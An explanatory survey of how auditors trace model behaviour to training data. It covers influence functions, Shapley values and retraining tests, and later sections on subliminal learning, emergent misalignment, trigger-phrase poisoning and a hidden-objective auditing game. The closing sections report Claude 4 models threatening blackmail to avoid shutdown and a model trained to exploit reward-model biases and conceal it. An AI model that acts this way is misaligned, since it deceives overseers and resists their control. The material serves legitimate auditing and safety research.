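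The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. The auditor removes the item z, trains the model again in the same way, and measures the change in some quantity f:

effect of removing z = f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

Here θ stands for the original weights and θ₋z for the weights after retraining without z. The auditor often chooses f to be the loss on a particular answer, known as the query. A positive effect then means training on z helped the model predict that answer.

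Retraining a model without each item in turn would take far too long. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained models with only 67 million weights on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. One training run typically took 23 hours on a high-end chip. Repeating the run without each sentence in turn would take about 6,400 years on that chip.

### The influence function

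An influence function uses calculus instead of retraining to estimate the effect of removing an item from the training data. It calculates how the weights would change if the item counted slightly less in training, then extrapolates to full removal. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula as follows.

Assume that training finds the weights θ* with the lowest average loss over n items. Now give z a small extra weight ε:

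θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

If ε is 0, nothing changes. If ε is −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing z. At a minimum the slope is zero, so

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

As ε changes, the weights have to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating at ε = 0 shows how fast they move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated shift in the weights when z is absent, and multiplying that by the slope of f gives the estimated effect:

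effect of removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The last factor is the item gradient, which determines the direction in which z pulls on the weights. The inverse Hessian makes the shift large where the rest of the data hardly constrains the weights and small where it constrains them tightly. The query gradient, ∇f, translates the shift into a change in the answer. (If the query is z itself, the formula estimates z's self-influence.)

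A model with a single weight shows how accurate the formula is. Suppose the model is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, guesses the same value every time, and has a loss of half the squared error on each number. Its best guess is the average, 4, which gives a loss of 0.5 on a query of 5. Without the 10, the best guess would be 2 and the loss on the query would be 4.5, so the true effect of removing the 10 is an increase of 4. In the formula, H is 1, the item gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and the query gradient is 4 − 5 = −1, so the estimate is (1/4) × 6 = 1.5. This has the right sign but is less than half the true effect. If the 10 were one of 1,000 numbers with the same average, the true effect and the estimate would both be about 0.006. The formula is accurate when removal changes the model little, which is less likely for a large group of items than for one.

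### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Developers of language models usually stop before that point, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, so H may have no useful inverse. Researchers therefore replace H with a similar matrix that includes no downward curvature, and add a small constant, called damping, to its diagonal to make it invertible.

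This also changes what the formula estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that it approximates the "proximal Bregman response function". To compute this function exactly, one would start from the finished model and change how well it fits z, while penalizing large changes to its weights or outputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for large models. Even a perfect calculation can give a different answer from retraining from scratch. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) therefore advises separating the quantity one wants to know from the approximation used to estimate it.

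### Cheaper approximations

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can store it. Even the gradients are a problem, because each has as many numbers as the model has weights, and the auditor needs one for every document. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, use random projection, which compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods that work on compressed gradients and differ in how they treat the Hessian:

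- GradSim ignores curvature. It scores a document by the angle between its gradient and the query's, so a document scores high if training on it would push the weights in the same direction as training on the query.
- TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues developed, estimates curvature from the gradients themselves. It gives less weight to directions in which many gradients are large. Some of these directions reflect the standard phrasing of the queries and have little to do with any particular fact.
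- K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer of the network separately. It assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs, which lets it replace one huge matrix with two small ones. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this reduces about 350 billion entries to 1.2 million.

In this comparison, all three methods also scale every gradient to the same length, so that documents with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking. As a result, a score can rank documents but no longer predicts how much the answer would change.

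Trajectory-based methods don't assume that training reached a minimum. They follow the updates that the developer actually made. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, start from this formula for an item z used at step s of a run with T steps:

effect ≈ ηₛ ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) … (I − ηₛ₊₁ Hₛ₊₁)] ∇L(θₛ, z)

Here η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix. The last factor is the push that z gave the weights at step s. Each factor in the square brackets accounts for how one later update shrank or redirected that push. An auditor needs the training log and the intermediate weights to calculate this, and the result applies to one particular run with z left out of a single update.

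Deng and colleagues compared such estimates with the results of actual retraining, using a rank correlation that is 1 when both put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries momentum from one update to the next. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.372 to 0.734 at the highest learning rate they tried. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the corrected method reached 0.665 at a very low learning rate but only 0.276 at a rate twelve times higher. The errors also accumulate over later updates, so estimates are worse for items the model saw early in training.

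### Ten documents that teach one fact

Even perfect leave-one-out retraining can give a misleading answer. Suppose ten documents state the year Benedict XVI resigned, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it. An auditor who retrained the model ten times, leaving out a different one of these documents each time, would measure an effect of zero for each, although a model trained without any of the ten would not learn the year.

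The ten single effects also add up to zero. If the auditor instead started with none of the documents and measured the effect of adding each one alone, every document would get full credit and the sum would be ten times too high. Standard influence functions have this problem because they score a group by adding up its members' scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that choosing the documents with the highest individual scores ignores interactions between them and can over-count near-duplicates.

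The most direct solution is to remove the whole group and retrain. *GUDA* (2026) defines the influence of a group, such as all pictures in one artistic style, as the difference between a model trained on everything and one trained without the group. This shows whether the model learned the year from the ten documents together, but not how much each one contributed.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, do divide it. If documents are added to the training data one at a time, with the model retrained after each, a document's Shapley value is the change when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. In this example, only the first document added changes anything, and each document comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each has a value of 0.1. The table compares this example with one in which two documents teach the model something only together.

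| | Remove one | Sum of single removals | Remove all | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten documents, any one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Two documents, both are needed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Shapley values always add up to the effect of the whole group, but they don't predict what would happen if the developer removed one document. They also depend on what other people published. If an eleventh website copied the fact, every document's value would fall to about 0.09, even though the original ten hadn't changed. Calculating exact values for ten documents would require training a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible combinations.

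The influence formula used for the Vatican report gives a different result because it averages over models trained on random subsets. If each document has a one-in-four chance of being included, any one document makes a difference only when the other nine are all absent. This happens with probability 0.75⁹, so the document's influence is about 0.075. If each has a one-in-two chance of being included, the influence is only about 0.002.

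Asking whether a training item caused a behavior can mean several things. Removing the item alone shows whether it was necessary, given everything else in the corpus, and adding it alone shows whether it was sufficient. An auditor should say which of these they tested and which other documents were in the training data at the time.

Researchers have tried to build interactions into the formula. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term that accounts for the curvature of the query's loss:

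effect of removing group S ≈ (1/n) ∇fᵀ u + (1/2n²) uᵀ H_f u

Here u is the sum of H⁻¹ ∇L over the items in S, and H_f is the Hessian of f. In the example with four numbers, the second term raises the estimate from 1.5 to about 2.6, closer to the true effect of 4. For a group of k items that all pull in the same direction, the first term grows in proportion to k and the second in proportion to k², so the correction matters most for large groups of near-duplicates. In tests on six pairings of a small model with a dataset, the new estimates matched the order of the real retraining effects much better than the plain sum did.

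This correction considers the items in pairs, which would not be enough for ten fully interchangeable documents. Removing any two of them has no effect, because the model loses the fact only when all ten are removed. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) proves that redundant groups can produce such high-order interactions and proposes a compact way to represent them.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues tested how redundancy affects existing methods. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on documents about invented functions, so the answers could only have come from those documents. TRAK, a gradient method similar to TrackStar, found the right document about 90% of the time when each function had one document. When each function had 50, TRAK's top 50 results included fewer than 10% of the right documents.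 EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

Part of the problem is that a model's loss on a token hardly changes once the model is confident about it. Yu and colleagues show that the gradient of the usual loss equals 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. If p is 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient. Fifty documents that teach the same fact make the model confident, and each document's gradient then shrinks at the words that state the fact. When Yu and colleagues used log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The low scores were therefore partly due to the choice of loss, so a low score doesn't prove that a document didn't matter.

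### Do the scores find the right data?

Testing influence estimates requires a model whose ability is known to come from particular data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on the full corpus, and the other trained on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported certain facts. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each question, they counted how many of the ten sentences rated most influential had the filtered-out property.

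The three influence methods ranked sentences by how much more each sentence supported the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one. The table compares their best result with that of BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

| Filtered property | Share of the top ten with the property | Keyword search |
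|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | Up to 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, in a general corpus | Up to 35% | Worse |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest. Many of the other sentences ranked near the top were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The keyword search did badly on facts partly because the researchers compared a correct version of each fact with an incorrect one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the search favored any sentence that mentioned France. It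 did much better when they ranked sentences by the correct version alone.

Each comparison used only one training run, and filtering out facts was difficult. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts its corpus supported, but the filtered model failed on only 261 of them, so the removed sentences weren't necessary for most of the facts. The filtered model may have learned the rest from sentences the filter missed, or guessed them from related information.

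### Removing the influential data

Dai and colleagues took the next step by deleting the data with high scores and training again. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in five models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each pattern, they set aside every sentence that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They called these sentences "indirect evidence". For a pattern that determines when "themselves" is correct, one example is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves."

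In all 15 patterns and all five models, deleting the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points (range 3.2 to 44.4). Deleting the indirect evidence also reduced accuracy more than deleting sentences chosen by keyword search. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to test, it reduced accuracy more than deleting 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern itself. Deleting a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for deleting another pattern's.

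This is good evidence that influence scores can identify data that matters as a group. The researchers also measured accuracy on test sentences they hadn't used to choose the data. But they caution that the experiment doesn't show whether the scores predict the size of an effect. The biggest losses were mostly in patterns the models had barely learned. Even at this small scale, the study took 270 retrained models and about 5,700 hours of chip time.

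Influence scores have been less useful for deciding which fine-tuning examples to delete. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three changes to the same influential examples: deleting them, doubling their weight, and rewriting their answers. Their main experiments tested whether four models would decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting 2.5% of the fine-tuning data or doubling its weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, while rewriting had strong effects in the intended direction.

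They found the same pattern when they tested whether an OLMo model with 7 billion weights would refuse harmful requests. The table gives its scores on HarmBench, a set of such requests, where higher is safer. The influential examples are those that, according to their influence scores, most supported refusal.

| Change to the fine-tuning data | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
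| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Answers rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples did not reduce safety more than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight did not increase it, although the scores predicted both. Rewriting them to discourage refusal reduced safety much more than rewriting random examples, so the scores did identify examples where new text has an unusually large effect. That is useful to someone who wants to change a model, but it doesn't show that the original examples caused the refusals, because a rewritten example teaches the model something else.

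In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) also found that deletion did little. They looked at habits such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid, and scored 25,000 fine-tuning examples with several methods. Except for refusals, deleting the highest-scoring 10% or 25% generally reduced the habits no more than deleting random examples did. Fine-tuning only on coding problems produced many of the same habits. They suspect that most of these habits were already in the model from earlier training and that fine-tuning brought them out. This may explain why deletion worked better for Dai and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch.

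### Stating a fact and teaching it

The training documents most responsible for a factual answer can differ from those that state the fact. Chang and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. They gave it prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country" and used several methods to search for the training passages behind each answer. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar, another of the methods, was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the correct answer.

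They measured that rise by training the finished model for one more step on each passage. This takes less compute than retraining the model without the passage, but it only shows what the passage would add to a model that is already trained. The model might have first learned the fact from a passage that adds nothing at the end of training.

This is one reason a document can state a fact without being influential. If the model has already learned that Carleton College is in the United States, another page stating this fact has little effect. The page may also be one of many that state the fact, as with the ten documents above, or it may state the fact in a few words surrounded by unrelated text.

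A document can also be influential without stating the fact. Chang and colleagues found passages that made an answer more likely by reinforcing what kind of answer fits the question, or by mentioning a common name. Sindlinger and colleagues saw this in their Wikipedia model too. Of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten for influence, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, and 19% mentioned both. Some of this may be an artifact of the method. About a fifth of these sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably scored high because scaling all gradients to the same length gives more weight to a single name in a short text.

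A keyword search can find the source of a claim, while an influence method is meant to find the training data that made the model produce it. Chang and colleagues found that the two methods' results overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text.

Methods for measuring influence can also disagree with each other. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Agreement between methods that use different kinds of information was low and depended on the task. An auditor who reports the "most influential" document should therefore name the method, since another method might well rank a different document first.

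### Variation between training runs

Two models trained on the same data will usually differ, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. *f-INE* (2025) shows that the scores of three common methods, including influence functions and TRAK, change even when only the order of the data changes. A document can therefore look influential in one run and unimportant in the next. The paper proposes treating influence as a hypothesis test of whether models trained with the document can be distinguished from models trained without it.

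In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) also compare the whole range of models that training could produce. They found items whose removal hardly changes the average prediction but makes predictions vary much more from run to run. In one small example, the item with the largest effect on the average differed from the one with the largest effect on the distribution as a whole, so an auditor who looked only at the average would miss the latter.

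Random variation also makes a single retraining run weak evidence. Suppose that removing a group of documents lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point on average, but accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. An auditor would need about 63 runs with the documents and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at a 5% false-positive rate.

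Pairing the runs can reduce this number. Dai and colleagues gave each retrained model the same starting weights and data order as its original, which canceled out much of the random variation. All five pairs changed in the same direction, and the probability of a result that strong by chance was 1 in 32. A stricter test would need more pairs.

### What an auditor can claim

An auditor who has only a score can say that the method ranked the Vatican report highly for a particular answer, among the documents it scored. That is a good reason to test the report before others, but it doesn't show that the report made the chatbot sympathetic to popes who resign, or that the answer would change without the report. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which develops a method of this kind, warns that influence estimates are approximations and not definitive evidence about individual examples. Sindlinger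 and colleagues add that relying on them could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame.

To claim that the report changed the answer, the auditor has to change the training data and measure the effect. A convincing test would compare removing the report and its near-duplicates with removing an equally large random group of similar documents. It would use several paired runs and measure the effect on questions that weren't used to choose the documents. If the answer changes, the auditor can say that the group caused the change, but not that the first website's copy did. If it doesn't change, the model may have learned the same thing from other documents.

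An auditor who can't retrain the full model can run the test on a smaller one or repeat only the fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which training data affected small and large models in correlated ways, so a smaller model's results may also hold for the full model. But a correlation across many documents can have exceptions, and the Vatican report could be one.

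## Data that changes behavior without being memorized

Data can change a model's behavior without mentioning that behavior. The Vatican report is about a pope who resigned, which gives an auditor a reason to look at it, but other influential data may offer no such clue. Searching the corpus for suspicious words would miss it, and getting the model to recite it wouldn't help, because the text would look harmless. The evidence for such effects comes from experiments that compare models whose training data differed in a known way.

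### Numbers that carry a preference

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download:

1. They instruct a model, called the teacher, to love some animal, such as the wolf. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
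2. They discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, called the student, on these lists. The student never receives the instruction about wolves.
4. They put 50 questions about favorite animals to the student, 100 times each, and count how often the answer contains "wolf".

The model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it did so in up to 50.4% with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, in both fine-tuning and testing, the figure reached 97.9%. The fine-tuning data does not contain the word "wolf", and a model that recited the data perfectly would produce only lists of numbers.

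The model before fine-tuning is a fairly weak control here, because training on any list of numbers might shift a model's favorite animal. Comparing students of different teachers is more informative. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how each teacher's trait changes the probability that the student gives each possible answer. The teacher's own trait often became more likely, but sometimes a related one did, so an auditor who tests only for the suspected trait could miss the effect.

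Nief and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Schrodi and colleagues traced the influence to the positions in the lists where the teacher's number differs from the one the student would have predicted. Excluding those positions from training made the effect disappear.

The effect is fragile, though. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on for each weight matrix. The add-on's size depends on a number called the rank. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 add-on has only 65,536. The table shows how often the student, fine-tuned with Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves at different ranks.

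| System prompt during the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in fine-tuning | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |

The preference largely disappeared when the system prompt changed, and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, but that may not be the whole explanation. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through a service whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes that service as changing all the weights. If that is right, LoRA can't explain the effect in those models.

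According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model, although recent work has also found it between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. An auditor may therefore learn more from a record of which model generated a dataset than from searching the data.

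### Insecure code and general conduct

Also in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that expressed a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that departs from what the developers intended.

Control models support the claim that the data caused the misbehavior. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it did not arise in models fine-tuned on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. An auditor scanning for security flaws would have found them in both insecure datasets, although only one made the model misbehave.

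The effect varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected for interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and measured the effect as the difference in scores. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The model trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would track the person down and shoot them.

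They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 models with public weights, only two showed it in both runs, and three more showed it in one. In the two runs, the insecure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.06 and 4.42 points lower than the secure-code version, and for Qwen3-235B the differences were 1.02 and 1.21 points. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* used the same kind of control and found lower alignment in all four of the large models it tested.

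Both models that showed the effect consistently had more than 200 billion weights. An auditor who tried the insecure code on a smaller model to save money would probably have concluded that it was harmless. The length of training matters too. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps but was no more misaligned than its control, and the misalignment appeared only with further training on the same data.

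An audit can also miss the effect if its prompts don't resemble the data that caused it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard eight questions. With a system prompt that resembled the coding data, misaligned answers returned on two of the eight.

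### A small number of documents

In these experiments, all or most of the fine-tuning data pushed the model the same way. A tiny share of a pretraining corpus can also change a model's behavior. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents could implant a behavior in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained 72 models, with three runs for each setting. Models trained with only 100 such documents did not acquire the behavior, which is good evidence that the documents caused it.

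In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about one token in 600,000. The number of documents needed hardly changed even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. A document's share of the corpus is therefore a poor guide to its influence.

The model wrote gibberish only in response to a particular phrase, so an auditor who doesn't know the phrase might see nothing unusual in the model's answers and wouldn't know what to search for. Removing one of the 250 documents would probably change little, as with the ten documents that state the same fact. Writing gibberish is a simple behavior, and more complicated behaviors may need more documents.

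### Text about AI

Language models also train on a great deal of writing about AI, including stories about machines that turn on people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights:

- The baseline trained on ordinary web text, with whatever it contained about AI.
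- The filtered model trained on the same text after a word-based filter had removed most discussion of AI. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- The third model trained on the baseline's text plus machine-written documents in which AI systems misbehave. These made up about 1% of the total.
- The fourth model trained on the baseline's text plus a similar amount about AI systems that behave well.

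The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. For example, the model could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. The questions came in two sets. The researchers based the added documents on situations from one set and wrote none for the other. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

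| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column of figures is better evidence of influence on behavior, because nobody wrote documents covering those questions, so the models can't have memorized the answers from them. The good examples had a large effect there, while the bad ones had none. The filtered model also did better than the baseline, but the filter removed nearly everything about AI, so the improvement can't be attributed specifically to removing stories about evil machines.

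Each row comes from a single training run because one run took about 20,000 hours of chip time. The reported error margins account only for variation in how the researchers worded and ordered the options. A 6-percentage-point difference could therefore be random variation between runs, but a 36-point difference is much harder to explain that way.

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models in the same way to turn them into assistants. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples now also did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behavior early in training might make it easier to correct later. If so, the same text can make a model behave worse after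 one stage of training and better after the next.

### Attribution to a trait

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the suspect data beforehand. An auditor who starts from a strange behavior has to find the data responsible. Influence functions can rank the training data, but normally only for one particular answer, and the top results often share incidental words with that answer.

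Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, rank the data by its effect on a trait instead. While a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction v in these activations that becomes stronger when the model shows a trait such as malice. The strength of the trait on a text x is then f_v(x) = v · a(x), where a(x) stands for the activations. Putting f_v into the influence formula in place of the loss on an answer gives

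effect of removing z on the trait ≈ (1/n) ∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A negative value means that training on z strengthened the trait. In one example, an answer recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions connected this answer to training texts on legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence connected it to texts on oppression, crime and conspiracy theories.

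They checked the rankings by removing data and retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half of the examples were normal and half contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to math problems. Another model rated how "evil" the fine-tuned model was. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the rating for all four datasets, and keeping mainly those examples raised it. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset.

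Deletion worked much better here than for Luo and colleagues or for Rosser and Lee, probably because Kowal and colleagues had deliberately made half of each fine-tuning dataset bad, so the data contained a strong cause of the behavior that deletion could remove.

Ranking 1,000 examples with Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to calculate H⁻¹. A simplified version, which only measures how strongly each training text activates the direction v, took 57 seconds. It works well when the training text resembles the trait, but it sometimes failed completely on the incorrect mathematics answers, which a person reading through the data would also be unlikely to suspect.

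*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which gives each training example and each bad answer a two-part signature. One part is the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and the other is the direction in which those activations would have to change for the model to start the response. The method ranks training examples by how similar their signatures are to that of the bad answer.

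Li and colleagues planted harmful examples in ordinary fine-tuning data and tested whether their method could find them. For Llama 2 7B, 99.6% of the method's 100 top-ranked examples were planted, compared with 42.5% for the best of six earlier methods and 5.6% for ordinary influence functions. The planted examples as a group clearly caused the harmful behavior, since the model gave harmful answers to 100% of the test requests after training on the mixed data but to only 0.53% after training on the clean part alone. The evidence for the ranking is weaker, because finding a planted example doesn't show that removing it would change the model's behavior. The planted examples also resembled the behavior they caused, which makes them easier to find than number lists that make a model prefer wolves.

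### Searching for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then tested whether four teams could discover it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training worked. The model first trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. One of these biases was a preference for answers that recommend movies. The model then learned to exploit most of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

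The three teams that had the model's weights and its training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the game doesn't show how much the training data would have helped without the weights. The data probably helped a great deal, since the invented documents described the biases openly.

Outputs can reveal even less than they did in the original game. Marks and colleagues found two unusual prompting methods that made their model mention the biases, in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to withstand questioning, and both methods then almost never worked. The model still exploited biases that appeared only in the documents and that none of its training examples demonstrated.

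### Developers' accounts of strange behavior

Developers have the corpus, the weights and the means to retrain, so they could base their explanations on the strongest evidence. In practice, they usually look for a plausible cause and fix the problem.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 safety report, Anthropic describes an early version of the model that sometimes acted as if it worked for "Jones Foods", a fictional poultry company, and had been told to play down concerns about animal welfare. The company came from a published Anthropic experiment. About 150,000 transcripts from it had ended up in the pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the fictional setting. Anthropic believes the model learned to fill in the missing instructions. If so, searching the transcripts for those instructions might have found no exact match, even though the transcripts were the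 source.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Anthropic did not report retraining the model without the transcripts, and it reduced the behavior by adding new training examples. The match is still convincing, because a model is unlikely to invent the same company by chance, and the behavior appeared most often with the experiment's unusual format or with questions about animal welfare. The match doesn't show that the transcripts changed the model in other ways, which Anthropic considers very unlikely after running some small experiments. Anthropic now adds markers to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from training.

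The same system card reports that early versions of the model often obeyed system prompts that asked for clearly harmful behavior. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with such prompts. Anthropic doesn't think the omission was the only cause, and it fixed the problem with several changes at once, so nobody can tell how much the missing dataset mattered.

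OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and found that the reward for sounding nerdy favored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. During training, mentions also rose at nearly the same relative rate without the personality's prompt, which suggests that the behavior had spread beyond that personality.

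The check of the reward is stronger evidence than the usage figures, because it shows that training favored the habit. But the account reports no comparison between models trained with and without that reward. OpenAI has since both removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, so if later models mention goblins less often, that wouldn't show which change was responsible.

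The most thorough of these accounts concerns blackmail. In tests set in a fictional company, Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes Anthropic's public statement that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

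*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, along with stories about AI systems that behave well, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. The researchers think safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining.

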